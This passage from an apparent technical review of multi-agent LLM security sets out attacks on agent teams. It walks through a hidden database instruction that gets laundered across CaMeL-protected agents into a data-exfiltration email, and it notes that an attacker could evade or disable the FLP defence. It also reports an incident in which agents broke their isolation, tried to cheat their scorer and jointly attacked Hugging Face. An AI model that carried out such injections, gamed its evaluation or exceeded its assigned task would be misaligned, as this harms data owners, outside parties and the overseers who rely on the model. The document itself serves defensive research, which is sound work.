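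They didn't test an attack designed to avoid FLP. They argue that such an attack would be hard to build, because an image has to be retrieved repeatedly to spread, and FLP detects that repetition. But an attacker could accept slower spread to make the image harder to detect. If agents retrieved the image only half the time (β = 0.5), the rehearsals would show more variety, and by the formula the infection would still grow unless FLP removed it from at least a quarter of infected agents each round.

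FLP also depends on infected agents continuing to run the check. The attacker in these simulations can change an agent's album and chat history. An attacker who could rewrite an agent's instructions, as in MaMa, might turn the check off and use that agent to send out the image indefinitely. The other agents could keep deleting the image, so the infection might stay small without ever disappearing.

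### Protected agents that fail as a team

Attackers can also exploit the way agents give one another instructions, even when each agent has strong protection. CaMeL, a defence for single agents, divides the work between two language models. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program that specifies which tools to use and when. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but it can't use tools or change the program. If a web page contains a hidden order to send an email, that order never reaches the planning model.

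Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave this protection to all three agents in a team and showed that an attack could still succeed. An orchestrator passed work to a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague named Julie on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address as well. The attack then worked as follows:

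1. The database agent fetched the records. Its planning model had already written the program, so it never read the hidden instruction.
2. The orchestrator's second model summarised the records, and its program pasted the summary into a request to the notification agent. The orchestrator's planning model didn't read the instruction either.
3. The notification agent treated the orchestrator as its user. Its planning model therefore read the whole request as trusted, including the hidden instruction, and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

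No agent was compromised at the start, yet the notification agent ended up working for the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They also prove that the problem affects any team with a hierarchy of two or more agents and at least one source of untrusted text, provided that the agents can use one tool's output in a request to another.

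Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and a set of data. The receiving agent's planning model reads only the message. The program that runs the agents blocks any message that depends on a tool's output, so text from the database has to travel as data. In the example, the notification agent's planning model would read an instruction to send the attached content to Julie, but not the content itself. Julie might receive a summary with a strange sentence in it, but that sentence wouldn't cause the agent to email anyone.

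Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with five models on tasks such as managing email and booking travel, using 949 attacks per model. On average, the attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time against unprotected teams, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. With individual protection, about nine of the 4,745 attacks succeeded, all through boundary laundering. However, the attacks were adapted from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who deliberately targeted the requests between agents could probably do much better.

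CaMeL itself causes most of the drop in task success. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent individually lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Many failures happened because an agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data and couldn't add a step if the data showed it was needed.

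Multi-CaMeL stops untrusted text from taking over honest agents, but it does not necessarily protect a team from a member that is already compromised. If the attacker controls the notification agent, its replies reach the orchestrator as data, so they shouldn't be able to take over other agents, though the attacker can still misuse the email tool. If the attacker rewrites the orchestrator's instructions instead, the orchestrator can send harmful orders as trusted messages, and the other agents have no reason to refuse them. Peters-Gill and colleagues did not test either case.

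False data can also do harm without changing a plan. If the plan is to pay a bill only when the approver replies "yes", a compromised approver only has to reply "yes". The current software also misses some indirect ways untrusted data can influence a message.

### Weaknesses shared by several agents

Several agents can also be compromised at once without exchanging any messages. Suppose each of three agents has a 5% chance of being compromised over some period. If these events are independent, the chance that all three agents are compromised is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. But if the agents run on the same model, a single prompt could take over all of them. If an attacker has a 1% chance of finding such a prompt in that period, all three are 80 times as likely to be compromised this way as through independent failures.

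The table compares three versions of this team. The first has only the independent 5% risks, and the second adds the common fault. In the third, each agent runs on a different model, and each model has its own independent 1% chance of a fault.

| Agents compromised | Independent risks only | One model with a common fault | Three models with separate faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
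| 1 | 13.5% | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 0.71% | 0.71% | 1.00% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.02% |

If the risks are independent, a defence against one compromised agent is enough in about 95% of the cases where any agent is compromised. The common fault barely changes the chance that any agent is compromised, but it raises the chance that more than one is from 0.7% to 1.7%. Using three models lowers that to 1.0%, but it raises the chance that at least one agent is compromised from 15.1% to 16.8%, because the team is exposed to three possible faults. Using three models is therefore worthwhile only for a team that can withstand any one compromised agent.

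Where a designer uses each model also matters. In the bill-paying team, an adversary needs the approver and at least one other agent to steal money. If all four agents run on the same model, one fault gives the adversary all of them. If the approver runs on a second model, a fault in that model gives the adversary only the approver, while a fault in the first gives it the planner, drafter and executor. Neither fault is enough to steal money, so using two models can protect this team from either one, as long as the same attack doesn't work on both.

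Using a variety of models is only a partial remedy, because models from different developers may have learned from similar data, and agents may share other components. Ma and colleagues note that using one model throughout a team makes infection easier, but they did not test a mixed team. They ran the image attack on four models, one at a time, and without a defence it eventually infected every agent each time. All the agents in their main experiments also used the same software, CLIP, to choose images. A team with four models and one image-retrieval system might therefore still have a common weakness.

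Variety can also mean adding a weaker model. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, the same attacks succeeded 36% of the time against unprotected teams running on GPT-4.1 and never against those on GPT-5.5. Replacing some GPT-5.5 agents with GPT-4.1 would make the team more varied but probably less safe. Variety may also weaken rules such as SecMAS, which check for similar answers.

### Agents that began to coordinate unprompted

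In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company without any outside attacker controlling them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for a total of six days. They examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

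OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another through a shared internal service. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat the program that would score them. About 1,200 agents eventually communicated this way. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

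After one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, more agents quickly joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had already been active on the message board for at least four hours, over 90% took part. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some became coordinators and assigned work to others. Some risked failing their own tasks to get results that would be useful to the rest.

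Unlike the colluding agents in the experiments described earlier, these agents had no instructions to work together against anyone. By the definition used for compromised agents, f was zero. But a team defence that expects at most one hostile member would be just as vulnerable if several members began to misbehave on their own. A designer who has ruled out outside attackers still can't assume that all the agents will be honest.

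The incident is strong evidence that misbehaviour can be correlated on a large scale. Treating each agent's decision to join as independent would badly underestimate the chance of hundreds joining together. The cause of the correlation is less clear. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which suggests that a shared disposition contributed. But the agents also had similar tasks and similar reasons to cheat, and they read one another's requests for help. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, so they may have treated those requests as instructions.

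The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. Using two models didn't prevent the agents from cooperating, but both models came from the same developer. The published figures don't include how many agents OpenAI launched on each model, so they don't show which model's agents were more likely to join in.

One incident does not show how often this happens. The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those launched, and the 533 had already spent hours on the message board, so they were probably more willing to cooperate than most. There was also so much material that METR had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the analysis and expects that others remain.

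We can't tell from the incident whether a defence built against one compromised agent also works against several. OpenAI relied on isolation between agents, and the agents weren't a team whose members checked one another's work. Once the isolation had failed, there was no similar group with a different defence, or with only one misbehaving agent, to compare this one with.

However, it casts doubt on an assumption behind many of the defences. In MaMa, the attacker can't change the communication graph, and the guarantees for W-MSR depend on which agents can hear from which. The agents at OpenAI created connections that nobody had designed. If a team's safety depends on keeping two agents apart, the designer also has to check the services they share, since any place where one can write and the other can read may link them.

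## Finding the most damaging coalition in a given team

A designer can often work out which coalitions would be dangerous without being able to predict which agents an attacker will reach. For a small team, this takes little more than a list of what each agent can do. The list also helps a tester decide where to search for attacks and how much to conclude from a failed search.

### Working backwards from the harm

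Companies have long faced a similar problem with human staff. An employee who can both order goods and authorise the payment could invent a supplier and pay it, so companies give the two jobs to different people, a practice security engineers call separation of duty. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, defines such a policy by a set of permissions and a number k. No group of fewer than k people may hold all the permissions between them.

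In one of their examples, a purchase needs permission to order the goods, record the invoice, confirm the delivery and authorise the payment. The policy requires at least three people. Alice has roles in the warehouse and in finance, so she can confirm deliveries and authorise payments. Bob has roles in accounting and quality control, so he can record invoices and place orders. Neither can complete a purchase alone, but together they hold all four permissions, which breaks the policy.

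A tester can apply the same reasoning to a team of agents, calculating the smallest dangerous group instead of prescribing it:

1. Name one harmful outcome, precisely enough to tell whether it has happened.
2. List the steps and permissions that the outcome requires.
3. Mark which agents can supply each one.
4. Find the smallest sets of agents that can supply them all.

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri proved that checking a separation-of-duty policy is intractable in general, meaning that no known method is fast for every large organisation. However, the time needed grows exponentially only with k, the minimum number of people the policy requires for a task. A team of eight agents has only 255 possible coalitions, so a short program can check them all.

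### An eight-agent payment team

Suppose a company's payment team consists of a planner, a bill reader, a drafter, two approvers, an executor, a record keeper and a messenger. The harmful outcome is a transfer to an account that isn't on the bill. Only the drafter can create a payment, and only the executor can use the transfer tool, which requires approval from at least one approver. The drafter, both approvers and the executor each compare the account number with the original bill before they act.

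| Step | Agents that can supply it |
|---|---|
| Create a payment to the wrong account | Drafter |
| Approve the payment | Approver A or approver B |
| Make the transfer | Executor |

If honest agents never make mistakes, the adversary needs the drafter, the executor and either approver, so no single agent or pair is enough. The next table shows the number of coalitions of each size and the chance that a tester who tries 25 different coalitions at random misses every harmful one.

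| Compromised agents (f) | Possible coalitions | Harmful coalitions | Chance of missing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 28 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 56 | 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 70 | 9 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | Below 0.001% |

At f = 3, the chance of missing both harmful trios is (31 × 30) / (56 × 55), or about 30%. Trying 44 trios would bring it below 5%, and trying all 56 would take only a little more work.

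Picking the right trio doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because the compromised agents also need instructions that work together. If the attacker's instructions for a harmful trio work only half the time, and the tester runs each attack once, the chance of seeing no harm in 25 attempts rises from 30% to 60%.

A guided search, such as the one in MaMa, may do better than random choice because a model that reads the team's design can identify which agent holds the transfer tool and whose approval it requires. But guidance can also steer the search away from harmful coalitions. Planners were among the most effective lone attackers in the BAD-ACTS experiments, so a search might reasonably include the planner in every trio. It would then never try either harmful trio in this team, however long it ran.

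### Honest agents that supply a step

An honest agent can also carry out a step of an attack if someone deceives it. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which honest specialists pass an attacker's text along until it reaches an agent with a powerful tool. A list of compromised agents and their permissions would miss such an attack.

Suppose a compromised agent has an independent 10% chance of deceiving each honest agent whose help it needs, and that it can try both approvers.

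| Compromised agents | Honest agents to deceive | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | One approver and the executor | 1.9% |
| Drafter and one approver | Executor | 10% |
| Drafter and executor | One approver | 19% |
| Drafter, executor and one approver | None | 100% |

The smaller coalitions are no longer harmless. If a compromised drafter could try again with 50 bills without anyone noticing the failures, it would have a 62% chance of at least one fraudulent payment. The tester should therefore keep one list of coalitions that can cause the harm unaided and another of smaller coalitions that can cause it by deceiving particular honest agents. Attack experiments are most useful for the second list, because permissions don't show how easily a language model can be deceived.

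Several honest agents may also believe the same lie. The drafter, approvers and executor are useful checks on one another only because each opens the original bill. If they all relied on the bill reader's summary, a compromised bill reader could give them the same false account number. The drafter would write the payment, an approver would find that it matched the summary, and the executor would send the money. The smallest harmful coalition would then be the bill reader alone, which has no permission to act on payments. In the third step of the procedure, the tester therefore has to ask where each agent gets the information it checks.

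### When adding the best agent each time fails

Testing every coalition soon becomes impractical as teams grow. A team of 1,000 agents, for example, has more than 10¹³⁹ possible coalitions of 100. A common shortcut is a greedy search, which starts with the most damaging single agent and repeatedly adds the agent that increases the damage most, until the coalition is large enough.

The search can fail on the payment team. If honest agents can't be deceived, no single agent or pair does any harm, so the search has to pick its first two agents arbitrarily. Test results first differ at the third step, and by then the search may have picked a pair that belongs to no harmful trio. Five of the 28 possible pairs belong to one, so a search that breaks ties at random succeeds about 18% of the time, using 21 tests. Testing 21 different trios chosen at random would find a harmful one about 61% of the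 time.

Greedy search works much better when there are diminishing returns, a property that mathematicians call submodularity. Let H(S) be the harm that coalition S can cause. For any coalition A contained in a larger coalition B, and any agent v outside B, the condition is

H(A with v) − H(A) ≥ H(B with v) − H(B)

If two conditions hold, greedy search is guaranteed to find a coalition that causes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest harm possible for that number of agents. Adding an agent must never reduce the harm, and an extra agent must add at least as much harm to a coalition as to any larger coalition that contains it.

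Interchangeable attackers often satisfy this condition. If several compromised agents each have an independent 10% chance of persuading the same approver, the first raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, the second by 9 and the third by about 8. Agents with complementary roles violate it. An approver adds nothing to a coalition that contains only the drafter, but the attack succeeds when an approver joins a drafter and an executor, who are harmless as a pair. Majority votes can also violate it, because the last vote needed for a majority matters more than the ones before it.

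Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, studied how much of greedy search's guarantee remains when returns don't diminish. The answer depends on the submodularity ratio, γ. To calculate it, a tester adds up the extra harm from adding each agent to a coalition separately, then divides by the extra harm from adding them all together. γ is the lowest value of this ratio over all possible starting coalitions and additions. In the least favourable case, greedy search is guaranteed to find only a fraction 1 − e^(−γ) of the greatest possible harm, which is 63% when γ is 1 and 39% when γ is 0.5. In the payment team, the drafter, executor and approver each add no harm to an empty coalition but cause the full harm together, so γ is 0 and the guarantee disappears.

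Greedy search can still succeed without a guarantee. If the tester could measure the deception rates in the earlier table exactly, the search would choose the drafter or executor first, add the other, and then add an approver. But a success rate of 1.9% is hard to distinguish from zero, because even 50 runs would produce no successes more than a third of the time.

A tester can give the search a stronger signal by scoring steps towards harm instead of completed harm. A compromised drafter that creates a false payment has completed one of three steps, even if the approvers refuse it. The number of different steps a coalition can supply does have diminishing returns as agents are added, and in this team a greedy search on that number finds a harmful trio.

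However, completing most of an attack's steps may do no harm. Suppose an attack has six steps. Agent X can supply the first three, agent Y the last three, and agent Z the middle four. If the coalition is limited to two agents, a greedy search picks Z first and then either X or Y, which completes five of the six steps, well above the 63% guarantee. The attack still fails, although X and Y together would have succeeded.

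### Evidence from larger teams

*Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares greedy search with a method that plans ahead. The agents learn by trial and error and don't use language. The 18 tests covered a battle game, a taxi game and a rule-based simulation of moving agents, with teams of 50 to 400 agents.

The attacker has to choose which agents to compromise and what they should do. Training a new attack for every possible coalition would take far too long, so Li, Mao and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how much a coalition would reduce the team's reward. Its predictions had correlations of 0.97 and 0.91 with the results of real attacks in the two games. The greedy search used the predictions to pick the agent that would do the most immediate damage, while the other method used reinforcement learning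 to take later choices into account.

Planning ahead did more damage than greedy selection in 10 of the 18 tests. The largest difference came in a battle with 64 agents, 32 of them compromised, where greedy selection reduced the team's reward to −214 and planning ahead reduced it to −930. With 16 compromised agents, greedy selection did slightly more damage. Li, Mao and colleagues conclude that planning matters more when there are more attackers. The results from the games fit this, since planning ahead did more damage in all four tests with the largest coalitions, but in the simulation of moving agents greedy selection did more damage in both tests with the largest coalitions.

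These teams are easier for greedy search than the payment team, because a single bad soldier or taxi usually does at least some measurable damage. Simple rules were still unreliable. Picking the agents that could observe the most others was often little better than random choice. In the battle game, agents in the middle of the crowd have many neighbours, but those on the front line matter more.

### Removing agents from a successful coalition

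For a team like the payment team, a tester can avoid the missing signal by starting with every agent compromised. If the attack works, the tester restores one agent to its honest instructions and repeats the attack. If the attack still works, that agent stays honest. Otherwise, it returns to the coalition.

Here the attack still works after the tester makes the planner, bill reader, record keeper and messenger honest. Making the drafter honest stops it, so the drafter stays compromised. The tester can also make approver A honest, because approver B can still approve the payment, but the attack then needs both approver B and the executor. After nine attack attempts, one at the start and one for each agent, the tester has found that the drafter, approver B and the executor form a harmful trio.

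This procedure works only if the tester writes suitable new instructions for each coalition and repeats attacks that don't always succeed. It finds a coalition with no unnecessary members, which may not be the smallest one. If the planner could cause the same harm alone by another route, a tester who restored the planner first would miss that route. Repeating the procedure in several orders makes this mistake less likely.

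### Why the true worst case cannot become safer

The method of removing agents relies on monotonicity, the principle that compromising an extra agent can't reduce the harm an adversary can cause. This holds only if a compromised agent can still act honestly, and if the rest of the team and the scoring stay the same.

If these conditions hold, a rise in measured safety points to noise or a weak search; otherwise, the scores may not be comparable. In the taxi game, for example, lower scores are supposed to mean more damaging attacks, but in a team of 50 the lowest score rose from about 10 with four attackers to 366 with 36. The same thing happened when Li, Mao and colleagues chose the attackers at random. A weak selection method therefore can't be the whole explanation, and scores for different numbers of attackers probably don't measure quite the same thing.

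A tester can prevent some false improvements by starting each search with the best attack found using one fewer compromised agent. At f = 3, for example, the first candidate is the best two-agent attack, with the third agent's original instructions unchanged. The attack the search finds should then be at least as damaging as the two-agent attack, apart from random variation.

A search gives a valid upper bound on safety only if the tester measures the worst attack accurately. Suppose 25 attacks each work 10% of the time. If the tester runs each once, there is a 93% chance that at least one will succeed, and that attack will look perfectly reliable. Running it many more times corrects the mistake. The tester can also easily underestimate an attack, since one that fails 30 times in a row could still have a success rate of nearly 10%.

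### A protocol for testing larger coalitions

A test of whether a defence built against one compromised agent works against more could follow these steps:

1. Freeze the defence, including any records of past failures that it uses to adjust itself. Test the undefended team in the same way.
2. Search for new attacks at each f. Carry forward the best attacks from smaller coalitions, and allow the attacker to write instructions for agents that cooperate.
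3. Increase the search effort with the number of coalitions. In a team of eight, 25 attempts at f = 1 allow about three per agent. The same effort per coalition takes 175 attempts at f = 3 and about 219 at f = 4. Where possible, try every coalition at least once before refining the most promising attacks.
4. Include coalitions that contain the defenders, such as approvers, guardians and the manager that combines answers.
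5. Run the worst attacks again and report the worst result alongside the averages. Name the coalition, so that the designer knows which agents to protect.
6. Report both f and f/n, since the way a team reaches its decisions determines which one matters, and give the attack success rate with its unit. Yang and colleagues suggest names such as "per-run ASR" and "per-message ASR".

The worst result can be much worse than the average. Only 3.6% of the payment team's trios are harmful, but an attacker that can choose its targets will always pick one of them. The tester should also treat agents with a common fault as a single target.

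Including the defenders in the search can make the team look more or less secure. Suppose the company adds a guardian that checks every payment against the original bill and can stop it. If nobody can deceive the guardian, the adversary must compromise it too, so the smallest harmful coalition grows from three agents to four. But if the company also lets the guardian approve urgent payments, and those payments skip its usual check, a compromised guardian can take the place of an approver. Three agents are then enough again, and there are three harmful trios instead of the original two.

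### What a claim of safety covers

Even a thorough test covers only some harms and some ways of causing them. Yang and colleagues describe defences with a five-part "contract", which a developer can use to state the limits of a claim.

| Part of the contract | What the developer specifies | In the payment team |
|---|---|---|
| Path target | The harm and the route that the defence blocks | Bill payments to an account that isn't on the bill |
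| Observation | What the defence can see | The original bill, the draft and the approval |
| Intervention | What it can change, and when | It can refuse a payment before the transfer |
| Trust boundary | What has to remain trustworthy | The transfer tool, the stored bills and enough of the agents |
| Recovery | What it can repair afterwards | Nothing, once the bank has sent the money |

For this team, the developer can specify exactly which agents must be honest to keep the money safe. If honest agents can't be deceived, it is enough for the drafter, the executor, or both approvers to be honest. This is more useful than saying that the team tolerates two compromised agents, because with an honest executor it can withstand the compromise of all seven others. Both harmful trios include the drafter and the executor, so the company could reduce the risk most efficiently by giving extra protection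 to either one.

The path target matters because blocking one route may leave another open. Suppose the executor can set up a standing order with an approver's consent but no draft. A compromised executor and approver could then send money to the wrong account every month. The claim about bill payments would still be true, but the smallest coalition able to steal the company's money would have two members. The developer has to repeat the procedure for every route to the harm and use the smallest coalition found.

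The trust boundary can also change while the team is working. Yang and colleagues found that 42 of the 44 evaluations they examined used teams with fixed membership, but real teams may add agents or change their roles. In an example from Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, Bob places an order, loses permission to order, and then gains permission to pay. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can pay for his own order. An agent that drafts a payment and later becomes an approver could do the same, so the list of harmful coalitions must account for what each agent has already done as well as what it can do now.
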